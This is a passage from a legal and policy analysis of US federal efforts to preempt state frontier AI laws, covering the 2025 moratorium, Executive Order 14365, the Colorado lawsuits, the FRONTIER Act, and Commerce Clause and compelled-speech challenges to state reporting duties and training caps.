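In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. Hung (2026) points out that this moratorium would have blocked both existing and future laws, whatever their purpose, without replacing them with any federal oversight. States could not have enforced a cap or a reporting duty while it was in force. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

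Republicans tried again that November, this time through the yearly defence bill, according to Bullock (2025), a lawyer who studies AI policy. Congress left the provision out of the final bill.

### What the president can do without Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The text, in Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs federal officials to:

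- create a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court;
- identify state AI laws that the Commerce Department considers onerous;
- deny those states some federal broadband money, and consider making other grants depend on a promise not to enforce the laws;
- begin a Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws;
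- explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

The order creates a task force to challenge state laws in court, but it cannot repeal those laws or give the task force new legal arguments against them. To win, the task force must show that a law already violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The order's funding threat applies only as far as federal law allows, and a state could give up the money and keep its law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order.

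Federal agencies can displace state law only where Congress has given them the power. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Such a statement mostly explains how an agency reads the law, and a court can disagree.

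The order threatens reporting duties at least as much as caps. It specifically directs the Commerce Department to identify laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It also directs White House advisers to draft a federal law that would leave in place state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure". This exception might protect a limit on a data centre's electricity use, but probably not a limit on training operations.

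Political pressure can stop a state bill even when the federal government lacks the legal power to block it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said his AI transparency bill never reached a vote after the White House sent a one-line memo calling it "unfixable", according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

### The lawsuits against Colorado

A lawsuit can also weaken a law before a judge rules, as happened in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Trump had complained in his order that the act's ban on discrimination might force models to give false answers.

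On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing its AI law against alleged violations until the court decided xAI's request for a longer block, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). Enforcement was still on hold as of June. Governor Jared Polis signed a much narrower replacement for the law on 14 May. From January 2027 it will require businesses to tell people when they use automated systems in important decisions, explain bad outcomes and offer an appeal.

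Colorado had already delayed its act, and Polis had wanted changes long before xAI sued, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause. The dispute also provides little evidence about whether SB 53 is valid, because Colorado's act dealt with discrimination, not catastrophic risk.

### Two federal bills with opposite effects on a cap

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). It defined development to include training, so it would have blocked a state cap on training.

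The draft Great American AI Act's effect on reporting duties was less certain. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the act could displace all three state frontier laws. But the draft spared state rules on activities at or after a model's release, which might have saved the duty to report incidents involving a released model. A state ban on dangerous releases would have been harder to classify, because release itself fell under the exception, but the draft treated a developer's decision about whether a model was safe enough to release as part of development.

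More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal plan so far for governing frontier AI but thought its broad preemption made it harmful overall. He would have accepted preemption limited to state rules on transparency, audits and incidents in exchange for new federal rules on those subjects.

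The sponsors moved towards that trade in the FRONTIER Act, introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for public disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but only where these concern catastrophic risk or safety incidents. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing laws would survive, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

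The section covers any rule that requires a developer to obtain certification or other approval before training or releasing a model, so a state licensing requirement would fail. It does not mention a flat limit on training operations, so a cap of that kind might survive. A developer could argue, however, that the cap conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole, and a court might agree.

The federal bill would replace states' reporting laws with a stronger federal one. A federal official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which no state does. Developers would have to report stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 90-day violation that might cost a developer $1 million in Illinois could cost $90 million.

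The main federal duties would also cover some companies that the heavier state duties do not. They would apply to a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

States could still use ordinary laws that do not single out AI developers, as California does in its suit against OpenAI. But the research institute LawAI (2025) found little case law on what "generally applicable" would mean for AI, so defendants could dispute whether a given law qualifies.

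### Federal ceilings and floors

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would set a ceiling, so states could not add stricter rules in the areas it covers. A federal floor would instead let states adopt stricter rules than the federal law, but not weaker ones.

The Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter limits than the federal ones for factories and power plants, so if the federal limit for a plant is 100 tonnes of a pollutant, a state may set a limit of 80. For new cars, the Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards. California is the exception because it regulated car exhaust before Congress did. The Environmental Protection Agency must let California enforce its own standards if they are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones, unless the agency finds one of a few specified reasons to refuse. Other states can adopt California's standards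 but cannot write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

A similar exception for AI would let one state experiment without exposing developers to 50 different sets of rules. But the federal government could later revoke it. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three of California's permissions, including the one for its plan to phase out sales of new petrol cars, and California sued.

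*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, defends a uniform standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, wants a strong federal floor that leaves states free to deal with new harms. The case for a federal ceiling depends heavily on the federal rules being good and staying up to date, since states could not make up for weaknesses in them.

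Trahan has since proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's report on her summary of 19 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require more incident reports, and audits and disclosures where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

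| Federal proposal | State reporting duty | State cap on training |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Probably blocked for three years, except perhaps for released models | Blocked for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Blocked | Not mentioned, so might survive |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Survives if more protective | Probably survives |

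Someone would have to decide what "more protective" means. Suppose federal law required reports of injuries within 72 hours, while a state allowed 15 days but also required reports of near misses. The state law would allow slower reporting but cover more incidents. A court could compare the laws as a whole, as the Clean Air Act does for cars, or strike down only the 15-day deadline.

### After the midterm elections

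When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues.

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that Congress will be much less likely to displace state AI laws, because Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a floor. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone voted. The most likely result for now may be that Congress passes neither a floor nor a law that overrides state rules, which would leave the state laws in place. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had still not agreed whether federal rules should override state ones.

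### The Commerce Clause and the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer from this that states may not interfere too much with that trade, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, does not restrict Congress, which could itself cap AI training, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do temporarily.

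A company can challenge a state law on three main grounds. The first is that the law favours local businesses over out-of-state ones, and courts usually strike down laws that do. The second is that the law's burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, a test that courts call *Pike* balancing after a 1970 case. The third is that the law controls business that takes place entirely in other states.

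The Supreme Court narrowed these arguments in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Californians buy a lot of pork but produce little of it, so the cost fell mainly on farms elsewhere. All nine justices rejected the producers' argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state.

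The justices disagreed about *Pike* balancing, and the producers lost by five votes to four. Four justices in the majority thought the alleged burden on trade was too small. The fifth, Justice Barrett, thought it was large but that judges had no way to weigh money against moral objections to cruelty. The four dissenters thought the burden was large enough for the case to continue. Barrett and the dissenters, a majority of the court, therefore saw a substantial burden in a rule expected to raise costs by 9.2%.

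### Andreessen Horowitz's case against state AI laws

Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state AI laws impose large costs in other states for little proven local benefit. They reason that a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still release a harmful product.

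They also argue that AI companies lack the choices that pork producers had. A farmer could raise some pigs under California's rules, stop selling in California, or charge customers more. An AI developer cannot write a safety assessment for only the New York copy of a model. Many users pay nothing, so the developer has no price to raise for them. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot keep them out of a particular state.

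Some of this is persuasive, especially about open models, since the RAISE Act can apply to a developer with no office or customers in New York. Perault and Ramaswamy also cite a 2025 appeals court decision against a Minnesota law that controlled the prices of drugs sold outside the state, which shows that some judges still enforce limits on a state's reach after *Ross*.

Perault and Ramaswamy were writing in September 2025, mainly about the first RAISE Act and a California bill on automated decisions. New York has since dropped its release ban and exempted smaller companies from the heavier duties, which removes most of their argument about start-ups. The need to write one assessment for the whole country is also not a strong objection, because the court in *Ross* mentioned complying everywhere as one of the options. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can usually block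 customers by location. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that judges might treat free access as a business choice that the Constitution does not protect.

The costs also look small compared with those in the pork case, even if compliance took 1% of a large developer's revenue. States have broad power to protect their residents' safety, and a catastrophe could kill people in California no matter where the developer trained the model.

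A training cap would be much easier to attack, and whether it survived would depend on how legislators wrote it. A cap on training runs inside California would not regulate other states, but developers could avoid it by training in Nevada. A ban on offering Californians any model trained above the cap would resemble the pork law, which also regulated local sales according to how outsiders made the product. The burden would be far heavier, though, because a developer might have to give up its best model or build a weaker one for a single state. Judges may also find it easier to weigh lives saved against money than to weigh animal cruelty, so Justice Barrett's reason for siding with California might not help the state again. California would probably lose if it fined a Nevada company for training a model that never reached California.

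### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech as well as to censor it. The most lenient test for required disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising. Under that test, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. Other rules on commercial speech must directly serve a substantial public interest without restricting or requiring much more speech than necessary. If a disclosure rule goes beyond commercial speech and forces a company to give opinions on a disputed subject, the state usually has to show that the rule is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

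In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against a state law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the law probably forced companies to reveal opinions on controversial topics. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI disclosure laws create similar burdens.

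California's two climate disclosure laws are a closer comparison. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change and what they are doing to reduce those risks. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024, arguing that both laws compel speech.

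A trial judge refused to block either SB 253 or SB 261 in August 2025. That November, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 during the appeal but let SB 253 go ahead. The order was still in force when the court heard arguments in January 2026. It gave no reasons and did not settle whether either law is valid. Still, it fits the idea that a requirement to report a measured quantity is easier to defend than a requirement that a company describe its risks.

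On that view, the legally safest AI disclosure would be a plain number, such as the operations used in training or the hours agents worked unsupervised. An incident report also consists largely of facts. A safety framework is closer to the disclosures SB 261 requires, because a developer must explain which dangers it takes seriously and how it decides they are under control. California can reply that SB 53 lets developers choose their own position, and that buyers and the public have good reason to know how a company manages its own product. That defence is reasonable, but a court applying the strictest test might not accept it.

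A numerical risk target could make the problem worse. If a state required a developer to publish its estimate of the yearly chance that its model would cause a catastrophe, the developer could fairly object that the estimate was an opinion, since experts disagree so widely. The state could reduce this problem by having its own agency make the estimate.

A cap on training operations avoids the compelled speech argument because it does not require developers to say anything. Developers could still argue that a ban on publishing model weights restricts their speech, because courts have recognised computer source code as a form of expression. That argument is weaker against a limit on how much computing power a company uses.

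### What drafters can do in advance

Legislators have added clauses that reduce some of these risks. Under SB 53, California's emergency services office can designate a federal incident reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule does not have to file a second report with the state, but it violates state law if it fails to meet that rule. This makes it harder for a company to claim that it cannot obey both governments. The clause would work well alongside a federal law that set minimum standards, but it could not protect SB 53 from one that expressly barred states from requiring incident reports.

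Severability clauses limit the damage when a court strikes down part of a law. For example, the duty to report incidents could continue without the duty to publish a framework. These clauses help less when one duty depends on another. In Illinois, auditors would have little to check if the framework requirement were struck down.

Illinois's ban on local frontier AI rules addresses a small part of the complaint about a patchwork of laws. It does not affect differences between Illinois law and other states' laws, which only Congress or the states themselves can remove.
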